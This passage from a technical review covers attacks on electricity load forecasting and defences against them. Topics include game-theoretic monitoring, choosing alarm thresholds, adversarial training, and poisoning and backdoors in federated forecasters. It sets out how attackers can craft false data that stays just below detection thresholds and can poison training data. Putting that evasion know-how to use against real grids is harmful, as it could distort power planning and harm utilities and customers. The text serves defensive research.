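In the Nash equilibrium, the utility loses a lot because the attacker makes strong attacks most of the time, even though the attacker gains no more from them than from weak ones. If the utility could convince the attacker that it monitors slightly more than 71.7 percent of the time, the attacker would do better with the weak attack. Pilz and colleagues do not consider this possibility, but the utility's loss can be calculated from their numbers. It would lose 10 × 0.717 = 7.2 to monitoring and 1.7 to the weak attack, or 8.9 in total instead of 23.4.

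von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, proves a general version of this result. In two-by-two games of this type, an inspector who can commit does best with the same probability as in the Nash equilibrium, but earns strictly more, because the other player responds with the action the inspector prefers. The other player's payoff does not change. Here the attacker earns 0.1 either way.

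The next table, also calculated from Pilz and colleagues' numbers, compares several policies when the attacker knows the policy and responds to it.

| Utility's policy | Attacker's response | Utility's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| No commitment (Nash equilibrium) | Strong attack 63.7% of the time | 23.4 |
| Monitor every day | Weak attack | 11.7 |
| Monitor slightly more than 71.7% of days, chosen secretly | Weak attack | 8.9 |
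| The same, but the attacker sees each day's choice | Strong attack on unmonitored days | 18.5 |
| Monitor slightly less than 71.7% of days | Strong attack | 31.6 |

Most of the benefit comes from monitoring every day, which halves the loss. Randomizing saves only another 2.8. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) gives an example with a similar pattern, in which a player earns 1 without commitment, 2 by committing to a single action and almost 2.5 by committing to a mixed strategy. As in the two-sensor game, the defender has to keep each day's random choice secret. If the attacker could see it, the utility would lose 18.5, more than it loses by monitoring every day.

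The table also shows that monitoring too much is better than monitoring too little. Each extra percentage point of monitoring costs 0.1, while falling just short of the threshold raises the loss from 8.9 to 31.6. The utility does not know the exact threshold because it depends on the attacker's gains and costs. If a strong attack actually gained the attacker 45, for example, the threshold would be 77.6 percent, and a utility that monitored 75 percent of the time would face strong attacks every day. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, note that a defender who commits has to know the attacker's payoffs, but the attacker only has to observe the defender's strategy. They find it much harder to justify the assumption in a Nash equilibrium that the attacker also knows the defender's payoffs. Here, that would mean a household planning an attack knew what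 the utility spends on monitoring.

An announcement works only if the attacker believes it. Once the attacker has settled on weak attacks, monitoring achieves nothing, and the utility could save 10 a day by quietly stopping. An attacker who expects this will ignore the announcement. Von Stengel's inspector solves this problem with a "roulette wheel", a random device whose probabilities others can verify. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (2016) describes the usual justification for assuming commitment in security games, which is that a defender can build a reputation for a certain mixed strategy. It also studies cases in which the other player can observe only part of what the defender does.

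An attacker has difficulty observing whether the utility is monitoring. A strong attack reveals this, because the utility cancels the joint battery plan if it detects the attack. A weak attack passes whether or not the utility is monitoring, so an attacker deterred from strong attacks stops learning whether the deterrent is still there. The utility could let an outside auditor publish how many days it monitored, after the fact and without saying which days it would monitor next. A less honest option is to bluff. In *Deception Equilibrium Analysis for Three-Party Stackelberg Game with Insider* (2026), the defender of a small local grid signals stricter auditing than it may apply, so that an insider overestimates the risk of helping an attacker.

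Korzhyk and colleagues report that police at Los Angeles airport have used a program based on commitment to place road checkpoints and dog patrols. They also consider an attacker who does not watch the defender. For many security games, they prove that the best strategy to commit to is also a Nash equilibrium strategy, so the defender loses nothing by using it against such an attacker. The same is true of the 71.7 percent monitoring rate in the monitoring game. Against an attacker who plays the Nash equilibrium without watching, the utility loses 23.4 however often it monitors, so adding a safety margin to that rate does not increase its loss.

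### Does the utility lose what the attacker gains?

The assumption that the utility's loss equals the attacker's gain does not match the simulation. Under the strong mirror attack, the utility's revenue rises by 50.3 percent, because the other households pay much more. The 35.7 in the table is a saving on one household's bill. If every household normally pays 100, the other 24 together pay about 1,300 more.

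The utility does not necessarily keep this money. Higher peaks can make power more expensive to supply, and Pilz and colleagues argue that rising bills would damage the utility's reputation and drive customers away. But these losses have no particular connection to the attacker's saving, and the result depends heavily on their size.

If the utility cared only about revenue, it would benefit from a strong attack, so it would never monitor, and the attacker would make a strong attack every day. If it treated its customers' extra costs as its own, a strong attack would cost it about 1,296 and a weak one about 21.6 (24 bills, each up by 0.9). The attacker's payoffs would not change, so the utility would still monitor 71.7 percent of the time. But the attacker would make a strong attack on only 0.8 percent of days, because even a small risk of a strong attack would justify the cost of monitoring.

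Commitment would also help the utility much less, reducing its expected loss from 31.6 in the Nash equilibrium to 28.8, a saving of 2.8 instead of 14.5. The large benefit in the original example comes from assuming that a strong attack harms the utility only slightly more than monitoring and responding cost. The monitoring probability is more reliable because it depends only on the attacker's payoffs, and the simulation provides at least the attacker's gains.

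### What 71.7 percent means for a utility

Pilz and colleagues say that the mixed strategy is not straightforward to apply. Taken literally, it means monitoring on about five randomly chosen days a week. A utility that monitored only from Monday to Friday would do the same amount of work but leave every weekend open to a strong attack.

They suggest two other interpretations. A utility that serves many neighbourhoods could monitor about 72 percent of them. This would work as long as attackers did not know which ones were monitored. Or the utility could treat the probability as an index of how critical the threat is, to guide its spending on security. The index would be a poor guide, because it ignores the utility's loss. In the two versions of the mirror attack above, the harm from a strong attack was 35.7 in one and 1,296 in the other, but the index was 71.7 percent in both.

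The charge of 10 for each day of monitoring also needs justification. Most of the cost of an hourly check probably comes from building and updating a forecaster for the neighbourhood. Once the utility has one, running it every day costs little more than running it five days a week. Random monitoring makes more sense when each check takes scarce staff time, for example if an employee has to call households or compare their forecasts with meter records.

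### The attack that passes every check

Pilz and colleagues also identified the strongest scale attack that could alter every forecast without setting off any of the three checks. It has s = 1.29, which makes each household's peaks and troughs 29 percent more pronounced. In an hour when a household expects to use 50 percent more than its daily average, its false forecast is less than 10 percent above the true one, well below the 20 percent alarm level for single households.

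This attack lowers the attacker's bill by 1.5 percent and raises the neighbours' bills by 3.1 percent, while the peak-to-average ratio rises only from 1.12 to 1.13. The neighbours lose more than three times as much as under the weak mirror attack. Pilz and colleagues assume in their game that monitoring works, so they leave this attack out. They conclude that the attacker should always use it and the utility should not waste money on monitoring.

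The paper's cost figures do not support the first conclusion. In its example, altering all the forecasts costs 10 and gains only 1.5. This attack would be worthwhile only if the cost were much lower, which is possible if the attacker does not have to break into each home separately. The forecasts all go to the same utility, so an attacker who gained access there could alter 25 of them about as easily as four. The cost would then be roughly the same for every attack, and the monitoring probability for the mirror attack would rise to 95.2 percent, as it does when attacks are free.

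The second conclusion holds only if the attacker has no other attack available. A utility that stopped monitoring because it could not detect the 1.29 attack would also stop detecting the mirror attack, which gains the attacker more than 20 times as much. The utility could catch the smaller attack by lowering its alarm levels, but ordinary forecast errors would then set off more false alarms.

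## Setting alarm thresholds against an attacker who stays below them

Pilz and colleagues fixed their alarm levels in advance, at 10 percent for a neighbourhood and 20 percent for a single household. A defender can also choose the level as a move in the game, knowing that the attacker will look for the most damaging change that stays below it.

The usual method is detection by prediction. The defender trains a model to predict each reading from other data, such as earlier readings, nearby meters or the weather. If y is the reading, f is the prediction and τ is the detection threshold, the defender raises an alarm when

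|y − f| > τ

*Deep Learning-Based Cyber-Attack Detection Model for Smart Grids* (2023) applies this idea to load data. Its method compares reported loads with a forecast, flags outliers and replaces them with the forecast values. The more accurate the forecast usually is, the smaller the attacks the method can detect.

Defenders can also use the threshold to set the attack budget, which is less arbitrary than judging by eye which changes look suspicious. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting*, argue that real attackers are usually limited by the need to avoid detection rather than by a fixed cap on the size of their changes. They let the attacker make any change that does not raise the alarm rate above its normal level.

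### False alarms and hidden bias

Suppose a utility checks one load reading every hour. Without an attack, the gap between reading and prediction follows a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 20 megawatts. A year has 8,760 hourly checks, so the expected number of false alarms is

8,760 × 2 × (1 − Φ(τ/20))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

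An attacker who knows the prediction and the threshold τ can replace each reading with a value exactly τ below the prediction. This never sets off the alarm, and it lowers the readings by τ on average.

| Threshold | False alarms per year | Largest average bias without an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 40 MW | 399 | 40 MW |
| 60 MW | 24 | 60 MW |
| 80 MW | 0.6 | 80 MW |

The best threshold depends on what alarms and false readings cost. Suppose each false alarm costs $100 in staff time, each megawatt of error in a false reading lowers the day-ahead forecast by one megawatt, and the price gap is $20 per megawatt-hour. Lowering the threshold from 60 to 40 megawatts then costs $37,500 a year and saves $400 for every hour of attack, so it saves money overall if attacks total more than about 94 hours a year.

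An attacker who cannot see the prediction can alter the readings less without being noticed. If this attacker subtracts 20 megawatts from every reading and the threshold is 60 megawatts, the utility gets about 200 alarms a year instead of 24, which might well prompt an investigation.

The table is optimistic because it is based on normally distributed errors, which are rarely very large. With a Laplace distribution, which has the same standard deviation here but more extreme values, a threshold of 60 megawatts would cause 126 false alarms a year. To return to 24 a year, the utility would have to raise the threshold to about 84 megawatts.

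The utility could also check the daily average of the hourly errors. If those errors were independent, their average would have a standard deviation of about 4 megawatts, so a threshold of 12 megawatts would rarely cause a false alarm and would limit a steady bias to that amount. But load errors tend to persist. On a day hotter than forecast, the load may exceed the prediction all afternoon, and averaging then helps much less.

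### A game with many thresholds

*Adversarial Regression for Detecting Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Ghafouri, Vorobeychik and Koutsoukos, 2018) treats the choice of thresholds as a Stackelberg game, though for industrial sensors, not load forecasts. The defender predicts each sensor's reading from the other sensors' readings and commits to a threshold for each sensor. The attacker, who knows the system and all the detectors, then chooses the false readings.

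Let y_s be the true reading of sensor s, ỹ_s the reported one and ỹ_−s the reported readings of all the other sensors. To make a critical sensor c read as low as possible, the attacker solves

minimize ỹ_c

subject to

- |ỹ_s − f_s(ỹ_−s)| ≤ τ_s for every sensor with a detector
- |ỹ_s − y_s| ≤ η_s for every sensor
- at most B sensors altered.

The first constraint ensures that no detector raises an alarm, and η_s and B make up the attack budget. The attacker repeats the calculation for each critical sensor and attacks the one that allows the largest change. Making a sensor read too high is essentially the same problem.

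A false reading can set off the alarm on a sensor the attacker never touched, because the defender also uses that reading to predict other sensors' readings. Suppose three meters normally show the same load, the defender predicts each from the average of the other two, and every threshold is 3 kilowatts. An attacker who controls one meter can lower its reading by up to 3 kilowatts without setting off an alarm. An attacker who controls two can lower one reading by 4 kilowatts and the other by 2. The prediction for the third meter is then 3 kilowatts below its true reading, so a larger total reduction would set off its alarm. An attacker who controls all three can lower their readings equally by any amount without setting off an alarm.

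Ghafouri and colleagues prove that the attacker's problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. If the prediction models are linear, a standard solver for mixed-integer programs can find the best attack. For neural networks, the paper gives an algorithm that may miss the best attack. It replaces each network with a linear approximation, takes a small step and checks the result against the real networks. If the step would set off an alarm, the algorithm halves it and tries again.

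The defender chooses the thresholds to

minimize max_s D_s(τ)

subject to FA(τ) ≤ FA(τ̄) + γ

D_s(τ) is the most damage a hidden attack can do through critical sensor s. The paper measures this damage by how far the attack shifts the readings over a test period. FA is the total number of false alarms across all detectors, τ̄ is a baseline set of thresholds chosen without considering attacks, and γ is the number of extra false alarms the defender will accept. The model caps false alarms instead of weighing them against damage, so the defender has to decide separately how many are tolerable.

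The paper's heuristic algorithm starts from the baseline and repeats four steps:

1. Compute the best hidden attack at the current thresholds.
2. Slightly lower the threshold of the sensor through which the attack does the most damage.
3. Raise the threshold of the sensor through which it does the least, by enough to cancel the extra false alarms.
4. Compute the attack again. Keep the new thresholds if the worst damage has not increased, and otherwise try a smaller change.

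This finds a local optimum, so a very different set of thresholds might be better.

The possible gain is modest in a simple case. If two independent detectors have the normal errors used above and thresholds of 60 megawatts, and each megawatt of hidden bias does twice as much damage at A as at B, the worst damage is 120, where one unit is the damage from one megawatt at B. The defender can raise B's threshold to about 111, which makes false alarms there negligible, and use the whole allowance of 47 false alarms a year at A. But A's threshold falls only to about 56, because with normal errors even a slightly lower threshold adds many false alarms. The worst damage falls to 111, a reduction of 7 percent.

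### The simulated chemical plant

Ghafouri and colleagues tested the method on the Tennessee-Eastman process, a widely used simulation of a chemical plant. Its five safety-critical sensors measure the pressure, temperature and liquid level in the reactor, and the liquid levels in two later units, the separator and the stripper. In one simulated attack, false readings drove the reactor's pressure above 3,000 kilopascals within about two hours, beyond the safety limit and high enough to risk an explosion.

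The detectors predicted each critical reading from 36 other sensors and nine control signals. They were trained on simulations of 72 hours of operation, run from 20 different starting conditions. Neural networks predicted the readings more accurately than linear regression, but the attacker could usually shift the readings further without setting off the neural networks' alarms. Averaging a neural network with a linear model did not fix this weakness.

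A more accurate predictor is not necessarily a better detector. Accuracy on normal data allows a lower alarm threshold, but an attacker who can alter the predictor's inputs may be able to shift the prediction toward the false reading. The gap between the two then stays small, even if both are very wrong.

The threshold experiment used only linear detectors, with a baseline of one false alarm an hour across all of them. The stripper's level was the most vulnerable reading and the reactor's temperature the least, so the algorithm began by lowering the threshold for the level and raising it for the temperature. The final thresholds significantly reduced the impact of the worst hidden attack without increasing the total number of false alarms. One false alarm an hour is one per hundred time steps of the simulation, a rate that would give a utility checking its data hourly about 88 false alarms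 a year.

### Why load is harder to check

The same optimization could apply to electricity meters, with the weather and the time of day as extra inputs to the predictions. Even without an attack, prediction errors would be larger than in a reactor, where physical and chemical laws closely link the readings, because load also depends on the weather and people's habits.

Anand and Pappas trained a forecaster on a single electricity customer's hourly consumption, and its 12-hour-ahead forecasts were off by 6.53 percent on average. If such errors are normal and proportional to load, a threshold of three standard deviations would be about 25 percent of the load. The threshold would be about 7 percent for a regional forecast with an average error of 1.8 percent, which is New England's target for most of the year. An attacker could therefore cause a larger percentage error at a single meter without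 raising an alarm, but even a small percentage of a region's load is far more power than one customer uses.

Demand patterns also change over time. *A resilient cyber physical demand forecasting system for critical infrastructures* (2022) warns that systems that treat any drastic change in demand as an attack often have extremely high false alarm rates. Attackers can also avoid causing drastic changes. Jiao, Tang and colleagues note in *Ensuring Cyberattack-Resilient Load Forecasting with A Robust Statistical Method* that extreme outliers are easy to identify, but carefully designed attacks can escape detection and seriously affect the forecast.

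A limit on the gap at each meter does not directly limit the error in the forecast. Anand and Pappas therefore use a zero-sum game in which the defender first commits to a forecaster, and the attacker then maximizes the forecast error while staying below the threshold. They point out that if a linear version of their forecaster has a certain kind of instability, false inputs could build up a large error inside the model while barely changing the quantity that the detector checks.

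### Screening the data twice

Some recent systems combine several checks. Chen, Zhang and Liu (2026), in the journal *Electronics*, describe one for load forecasting that they tested on New England's load data from 2012 to 2014. It first separates out the seasonal pattern and uses a neural network to reconstruct the data, since a poor reconstruction suggests that the data are abnormal. It replaces suspect values with historical averages from the same point in the cycle. A further check then looks for abrupt changes using the second difference,

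y(t) − 2y(t−1) + y(t−2)

which measures how much the load's rate of change has itself changed.

The system classified 98.98 percent of the data correctly under four typical patterns of false data. It also raised the forecast's R², the share of the variation in load that the forecast explains, from 0.9053 to 0.9851, close to its value without an attack. But these patterns are easier to detect than false data designed to stay below the thresholds. A sudden bias of 60 megawatts changes the second difference by 60 megawatts when it begins. If the attacker builds up the same bias by 1 megawatt an hour, the second difference never changes by more than 1 megawatt.

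Even 98.98 percent accuracy could mean many false alarms. If all the mistakes were false alarms, hourly checks would produce 89 a year.

In *Uncertainty-Aware Federated Learning for Cyber-Resilient Microgrid Energy Management*, Babayomi and Kim (2025) detect attacks on solar forecasts by combining reconstruction error with prediction uncertainty. A detector that tolerates larger errors when predictions are uncertain should raise fewer false alarms on days with changeable weather. However, an attacker could wait for those days, much as the attacker in Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues' study picked moments when household demand was hard to predict.

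### Attacks on the detector itself

A detector learns what is normal from past data, which an attacker may have poisoned. According to *Forecasting* (2020), a review of the field, a poisoning method published in 2019 could fool load forecasting systems that included anomaly detection.

ul Abdeen, Roy and colleagues (2024), in *Defense against Joint Poisoning and Evasion Attacks*, address this problem for software that controls rooftop solar panels and batteries. Their detector uses linear regression to predict the command each device should receive, given the local load and the device's limits. It raises an alarm if the actual command differs by more than a threshold. The attacker can poison the training data and later send false commands.

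The defence solves one optimization inside another. The inner one fits the regression with the Huber loss, which squares small errors but grows only linearly for errors above a limit λ, so extreme training examples have less influence. The outer one chooses λ and the threshold to separate attacks from normal commands in a smaller dataset checked by experts. In the experiments, the main training set had 1,000 records and the checked set had 200.

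The table shows the detectors' accuracy after the attacker altered 30 percent of the main training set, changing each affected command by 100 percent. The standard detector used ordinary regression, with its threshold also tuned on the checked data.

| Size of false commands during use | Standard detector | Robust detector |
|---|---|---|
| 40% change | 71.1% | 83.6% |
| 70% change | 76.9% | 93.4% |
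| 100% change | 83.5% | 92.9% |

Accuracy can overstate how well a detector works when most commands are normal. In the checked set, a fifth of the commands were false, so a detector that never raised an alarm would be right 80 percent of the time. For the smallest attacks, the paper reports that the robust detector had a recall, or share of attacks caught, of 63.2 percent. But the paper's accuracy, precision and recall figures are consistent with each other only if precision and recall are averages over false and normal commands. If so, the robust detector raised almost no false alarms but caught only about 26 percent of the smallest attacks. The attacks followed fixed percentages, with some random noise, so the paper did not test the detector against an attacker who knew the threshold.

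An attacker can also corrupt the recent data a detector uses to make predictions. Madabhushi and Dewri (2025), in *Mitigating Over-Generalization in Anomalous Power Consumption Detection using Adversarial Training*, studied attacks that do this by changing demand itself. The attacker takes over appliances such as water heaters and car chargers and switches them on together, so the meters accurately record abnormal demand. The detector predicts a household's consumption each minute from the previous 60 minutes. In one test, an attack added 12 kilowatts for three hours. A simple feed-forward network soon began to predict the higher level, which closed the gap between predicted and actual consumption that should have raised the alarm.

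Madabhushi and Dewri retrained the networks with altered examples, a method also used to protect forecasters. They changed the last reading in 5 percent of the training examples by 4 to 13 kilowatts but kept the true value as the target, so the networks learned not to follow sudden jumps. The next table shows results for the simplest of the three training methods they tried, against attacks that added less than 20 kilowatts in more than 70 percent of minutes.

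| Network | Attacked minutes caught, before → after | False alarms in normal minutes, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 28% → 89% | 85% → 3% |
| LSTM | 50% → 94% | 52% → 5% |
| Convolutional network with LSTM | 61% → 63% | 36% → 41% |

More elaborate training did not always help. One of the other methods reduced the LSTM's detection rate across all attacks from 51 to 45 percent.

Gradual attacks remained harder to catch. Across all attack sizes and frequencies, the retrained feed-forward network caught 99 percent of attacked minutes when the extra demand came on suddenly, but only 80 percent when it rose in steps. In one test where the attack covered at least 80 percent of readings, the difference was 33 percentage points. Each step can look like an ordinary change in consumption, so Madabhushi and Dewri suggest judging the total increase over a longer period.

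These detection rates also depend on low thresholds. Madabhushi and Dewri set them at the 70th or 80th percentile of scores on normal data, so 20 to 30 percent of those readings scored above the threshold. In the main tests, the retrained feed-forward network raised false alarms in about 5 percent of normal minutes. At that rate, a household with no attack under way would have about 72 false alarms a day.

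## Training the forecaster against the worst inputs

Madabhushi and Dewri made their detectors more robust by retraining them on altered examples. A defender can do the same with the forecaster itself, so that false data that passes the checks does less damage. In adversarial training, the defender chooses the model's parameters on the assumption that an attacker will then make the worst allowed change to the inputs:

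minimize over θ: (1/N) · Σₙ max_{δₙ ∈ Δ} ℓ(f_θ(xₙ + δₙ), yₙ)

Here xₙ and yₙ are the inputs and actual load in training example n, δₙ is the attacker's change, Δ contains every change within the attack budget, and ℓ is a loss such as absolute error. This is a zero-sum Stackelberg game in which the defender moves first. If Δ allows no changes, the game reduces to ordinary training.

The usual algorithm alternates between the two players:

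1. Train the forecaster on clean data.
2. Hold the parameters fixed and find the most damaging allowed change to each training example.
3. Hold those changes fixed and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce the error on the altered examples, with the true loads as targets.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the error under attack stops falling.

Step 3 treats the worst change as fixed, even though it depends on the parameters. Danskin's theorem justifies this if step 2 has found the single worst change, because the slope of the worst-case loss then equals the slope of the ordinary loss at that change.

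### An exact solution for linear forecasters

Suppose the forecast is b + w₁x₁ + … + w_m x_m, the loss is absolute error, and the attacker can change every input by up to ε. As in the three-city example, the attacker can then shift the forecast in either direction by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. If the error without an attack is r, the worst error is

|r| + ε(|w₁| + … + |w_m|)

The second term is the same for every training example. The defender's problem is therefore to

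minimize (1/N) · Σₙ |rₙ| + ε · Σⱼ |wⱼ|

This is ordinary absolute-error regression with a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights. A linear-programming solver can find the best weights directly, so the defender does not need to alternate.

The penalty discourages large weights that normally offset each other, such as 50 megawatts per degree for one city and −40 for its neighbour. Suppose a model with those weights has an average error of 40 megawatts without an attack, while a simpler model with weights of 10 and 0 has an average error of 60. If an attacker can change each temperature by up to ε degrees, the errors become 40 + 90ε and 60 + 10ε. The simpler model is better when ε is more than a quarter of a degree, and at one degree its error is 70 megawatts, compared with 130 for the other model.

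The budget can also differ between inputs. If the attacker can change input j by up to εⱼ, the penalty becomes Σ εⱼ|wⱼ|. Calendar inputs, which the attacker cannot falsify, carry no penalty, so training makes the forecaster rely somewhat less on weather inputs and more on calendar inputs.

Training on one fixed attack can leave the forecaster vulnerable to an attacker who responds to the trained model. Suppose a forecaster adds 60 megawatts per degree and the attacker always lowers the temperature input by 3 degrees, which makes the forecast 180 megawatts too low. A defender who retrains on this data can correct the error by adding 180 megawatts to every forecast. If the attacker then raises the temperature input by 3 degrees, the forecast is 360 megawatts too high, twice the original error.

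The min-max solution avoids this problem because it accounts for both directions. The loss is convex in the weights, so a version of the minimax theorem applies, and the game has a Nash equilibrium in which the defender uses the same weights every day and the attacker randomizes.

### Why neural networks have no such guarantee

For a neural network, both steps of the algorithm can fail. The search in step 2 may stop at a change that is worse than all similar changes but not the worst overall. Step 3 may stop at parameters that no small adjustment improves, even though very different parameters would do better. A perfect solution would still only be the best network for a defender who must commit to one before the attacker acts. It might not be part of a Nash equilibrium, because the defender might want to switch networks once the attacker had chosen a change.

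Anand and Pappas used this kind of training against attackers who avoid detection. Their search follows the gradient of the forecast error and stops when the next step would cross the detection threshold. Training reduced the average absolute error under attack by up to 10 percent. But they found that an attack that used no gradients could cause at least 33 percent more error than a gradient search with small steps. A defender who trains against the gradient search may not be prepared for the stronger attack.

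Adversarial training can also take a lot of computation, since the defender has to compute new attacks throughout training. *Detect, Repair and Audit* warns that the computation can be heavy for large pre-trained forecasting models and that the training can overfit to known attacks. The paper also assumes that the defender cannot change the forecaster's parameters, which would be true of a utility that uses a supplier's model. Such a utility has to rely on checking and repairing its data.

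### Training against blocked weather data

Xu and Teng avoided the problem with step 2 because their network was small enough for them to compute the worst set of blocked weather inputs exactly. They trained on about four years of hourly load data from a city. Solving the attacks one at a time would have taken half an hour per pass through the data, but solving them in parallel took 1.7 minutes.

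Training generally cut the shift in the forecast under attack by more than half. The attacks were computed against the retrained networks, so the attacker responded to the defence. The average error without an attack rose from 6.07 percent to 6.88 percent when training replaced blocked values with averages, and to 6.95 percent when it used zeros. Zeros made the attack stronger, and training with them also gave better protection when the operator replaced blocked values with averages.

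Xu and Teng measured the shift from the same network's forecast without an attack, not from the actual load. A network whose forecast didn't depend on the weather at all would have a shift of zero, so the rise in ordinary error is an important part of the result.

The training loss adds the error without an attack, the error when the attacker pushes the forecast up, and the error when the attacker pushes it down. Weighting all three equally amounts to assuming that attacks happen two-thirds of the time. A utility that expected attacks on 1 percent of days would give each attack term a weight of about 0.005 and would probably lose less accuracy on normal days.

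### Bayesian training and a layered ensemble

Zhou, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Load Forecasting towards Adversarial Attacks via Bayesian Learning*, instead used Bayesian training, which gives a network a probability distribution over its parameters rather than a single value for each. They proved that their method can make load forecasts more robust to attackers with various objectives without reducing accuracy. In their experiments, a faster approximation of the method was more robust than four other recent methods.

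An attack on such a forecaster should account for the whole distribution of parameters, because an input change that fools the forecaster with one set of parameters may not fool it with another. Dbouk and Shanbhag showed how much this can matter when they attacked random mixtures of image classifiers.

*Stackade Ensemble Learning for Resilient Forecasting* (Bin Kamilin and Yamaguchi, 2025) combines training on altered data with repairs to the inputs. The system fills in missing values, tries to remove the attacker's changes, and rescales the data for the season. Several forecasters then compare the data before and after these corrections, and a final model combines their forecasts. This gives the system a chance to compensate for a poor correction.

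They tested it on New York City's load from January to March 2024, forecasting an hour ahead in five-minute steps. The table shows the average error in megawatts. Attack sizes are measured on the scaled data that the models use.

| Attack size | Full ensemble | Corrections and one forecaster | No defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.7 | 41.7 | 70.7 |
| 0.01 | 42.9 | 49.3 | 85.8 |
| 0.05 | 72.1 | 79.1 | 249.7 |
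| 0.09 | 106.1 | 118.8 | 437.3 |

The undefended forecaster is a different kind of network and was less accurate even without an attack. At the largest attack size, its error rose to about six times its normal level, while the ensemble's rose to about two and a half times. Most of the protection came from correcting the data. The extra forecasters helped more with missing values. When half the readings were missing, the average error was 62.9 megawatts with the full ensemble and 95.1 with corrections alone.

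The attacker in this test planned its changes using a copy of the ordinary forecaster, without the correction stage, and the changes were no larger than those in the system's training data. An attacker who copied the whole system could search for changes that still cause errors after correction, so the table may understate the errors a determined attacker could cause.

### An attacker with costs of its own

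Adversarial training assumes that the attacker wants to maximize the defender's loss and can make any change within the budget without penalty. It is a special case of Michael Brückner and Tobias Scheffer's 2011 Stackelberg prediction games, which allow the two players to have different objectives. In these games, the defender still commits to a model first, but anticipates an attacker who maximizes its own gain minus a penalty for altering the data.

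For example, suppose an attacker earns $20 for each megawatt-hour by which it lowers an hourly forecast, and changing the temperature by δ degrees costs $300 × δ². If the forecaster's weight on temperature is w, the attacker's profit is

20wδ − 300δ²

which is largest at δ = w/30. With a weight of 60 megawatts per degree, the attacker changes the temperature by 2 degrees and lowers the forecast by 120 megawatts. If the defender halves the weight to 30, the attacker changes the temperature by only 1 degree and the forecast falls by 30 megawatts, a quarter as much. Under a fixed budget, halving the weight would only halve the damage.

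A defender who knew these payoffs exactly could keep the weight at 60 and add 120 megawatts to every forecast to cancel the attack. But the forecast would then be 120 megawatts too high on any day without an attack, and 60 megawatts too high if altering the data cost the attacker twice as much as expected. The min-max approach is more cautious but does not require the defender to know the attacker's costs.

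### When the attacker moves first

An evasion attacker responds to a finished model, but a poisoning attacker moves first, and the defender's training is the response. The attacker's problem is to

maximize over D̃: Σ ℓ(f_θ*(x), y) over future data

where θ* minimizes Σ ℓ(f_θ(x), y) over the altered training data D̃

The false training data D̃ must stay within the attack budget. Choosing it is a bilevel problem, like the attacks on dispatch, except that the inner problem is training a forecaster instead of scheduling generators. For a simple model, researchers can replace the inner problem with its optimality conditions, as they do for dispatch. For a neural network, testing each possible D̃ exactly would require retraining the network, so attackers usually use approximations.

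The defender can still influence the outcome by choosing a training method before the attack. Suppose an archive contains ten past loads of 100 megawatts each, and the forecast is a single number. Training on squared error makes the forecast the mean of the loads, and training on absolute error makes it the median. The attacker raises some of the loads by 50 megawatts.

| Loads altered | Forecast from squared error | Forecast from absolute error |
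|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 115 MW | 100 MW |
| 4 of 10 | 120 MW | 100 MW |
| 6 of 10 | 130 MW | 150 MW |

The median ignores the false loads while they are a minority, but does worse than the mean once they are a majority.

In *A robust support vector regression model for electric load forecasting*, Luo, Hong and colleagues (2022) tried to protect forecasts even when most of the past load data is false. Their method first fits an absolute-error regression and measures how far each past load is from the fit. It then fits a second model that gives less weight to loads whose errors are far from the median error. They took two years of hourly loads from a forecasting competition, altered a random selection of them, trained the model on the result, and tested its forecasts on the following year's clean data. The table gives the average percentage error.

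| Training loads altered | Average change (standard deviation) | Linear regression | Absolute-error regression | Weighted method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5.2% | 5.3% | 5.4% |
| 50% | +50% (50 points) | 22.7% | 6.0% | 5.6% |
| 70% | +50% (50 points) | 32.5% | 20.6% | 9.6% |
| 70% | +50% (25 points) | 32.4% | 31.8% | 28.3% |

With 70 percent of the loads altered, the weighted method did well when the changes varied widely, but its error almost tripled when they were more uniform. Luo and colleagues say the error is lower under widely varying changes mainly because more of the altered loads are then too low, which offsets those that are too high. Another likely reason is that uniform false loads form a consistent pattern, which the first regression may follow. The method would then give less weight to the true loads.

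The changes were random, so the attacker did not respond to the defence. But the last two rows suggest that an attacker could adapt by making the false loads more consistent without increasing the average change. Luo and colleagues also list attacks they did not test, including a slowly growing bias and false weather data.

### Poisoning a shared model

Poisoning is a particular risk in federated learning, in which participants, such as buildings, train a model together without sharing their data. Each building trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends the parameters to a server, which averages them and sends the result back. One compromised building can therefore affect the forecasts for all the buildings.

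Sievers, Kumbhani and colleagues (2026), in *Towards secure federated learning for energy forecasting under adversarial attacks*, tested this with half-hourly data from 20 Australian households. They compared random noise with changes produced by a second neural network trained to increase a forecaster's error. In their main tests, the households trained in pairs, so one compromised household supplied half of the average.

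At the largest attack size, the learned changes raised the other households' error by 131 percent for solar forecasts and 46 percent for load forecasts. Solar output follows a similar pattern at every house, which may help false patterns spread. These attacks were large, since the changes could be as large as 0.9 on the normalized scale, while the load forecasts' typical error was about 0.12.

They also tested backdoors, a form of poisoning meant to make forecasts fail only under chosen conditions. The attacker altered only the training data for 10:30 to 12:30, and the error of solar forecasts in those hours rose by up to 48 percent. The more sophisticated learned changes did not always do more damage than random noise. For load forecasts, they raised the error by 9 percent, compared with 14 percent for noise.

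The next table shows how three defences affected the error in poisoned load forecasts. The percentages are relative to the shared model's error with no attack and no defence.

| Defence | Random noise | Learned changes |
|---|---|---|
| None | +20.1% | +45.7% |
| Less weight for participants with high validation error | +16.9% | +3.7% |
| Groups of five instead of two | +3.3% | +1.1% |
| Retraining on each household's own data | −11.4% | −11.2% |
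| All three | −17.2% | −16.9% |

Each honest household retrains the model after the attack, using data the attacker has not touched. However, the negative figures come partly from adapting the model to each household, which would help even without an attack. Comparing these models with retrained models that had never been poisoned would isolate the effect on security. The larger groups still had only one compromised member each, so the attacker's share of the average fell from a half to a fifth.

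Sievers and colleagues trained the learned attack against a separate, fixed forecaster and did not retrain it for each defence. An attacker who knew that the server gave less weight to participants with high validation error could look for changes that kept this error low. The backdoor may already have kept it low, because it affected only two hours of the day. The learned backdoor raised the load error in those hours by 12.8 percent with this weighting in place, compared with 9.9 percent without it. An attacker who expected households to retrain could look for shared parameters from which retraining recovers slowly.

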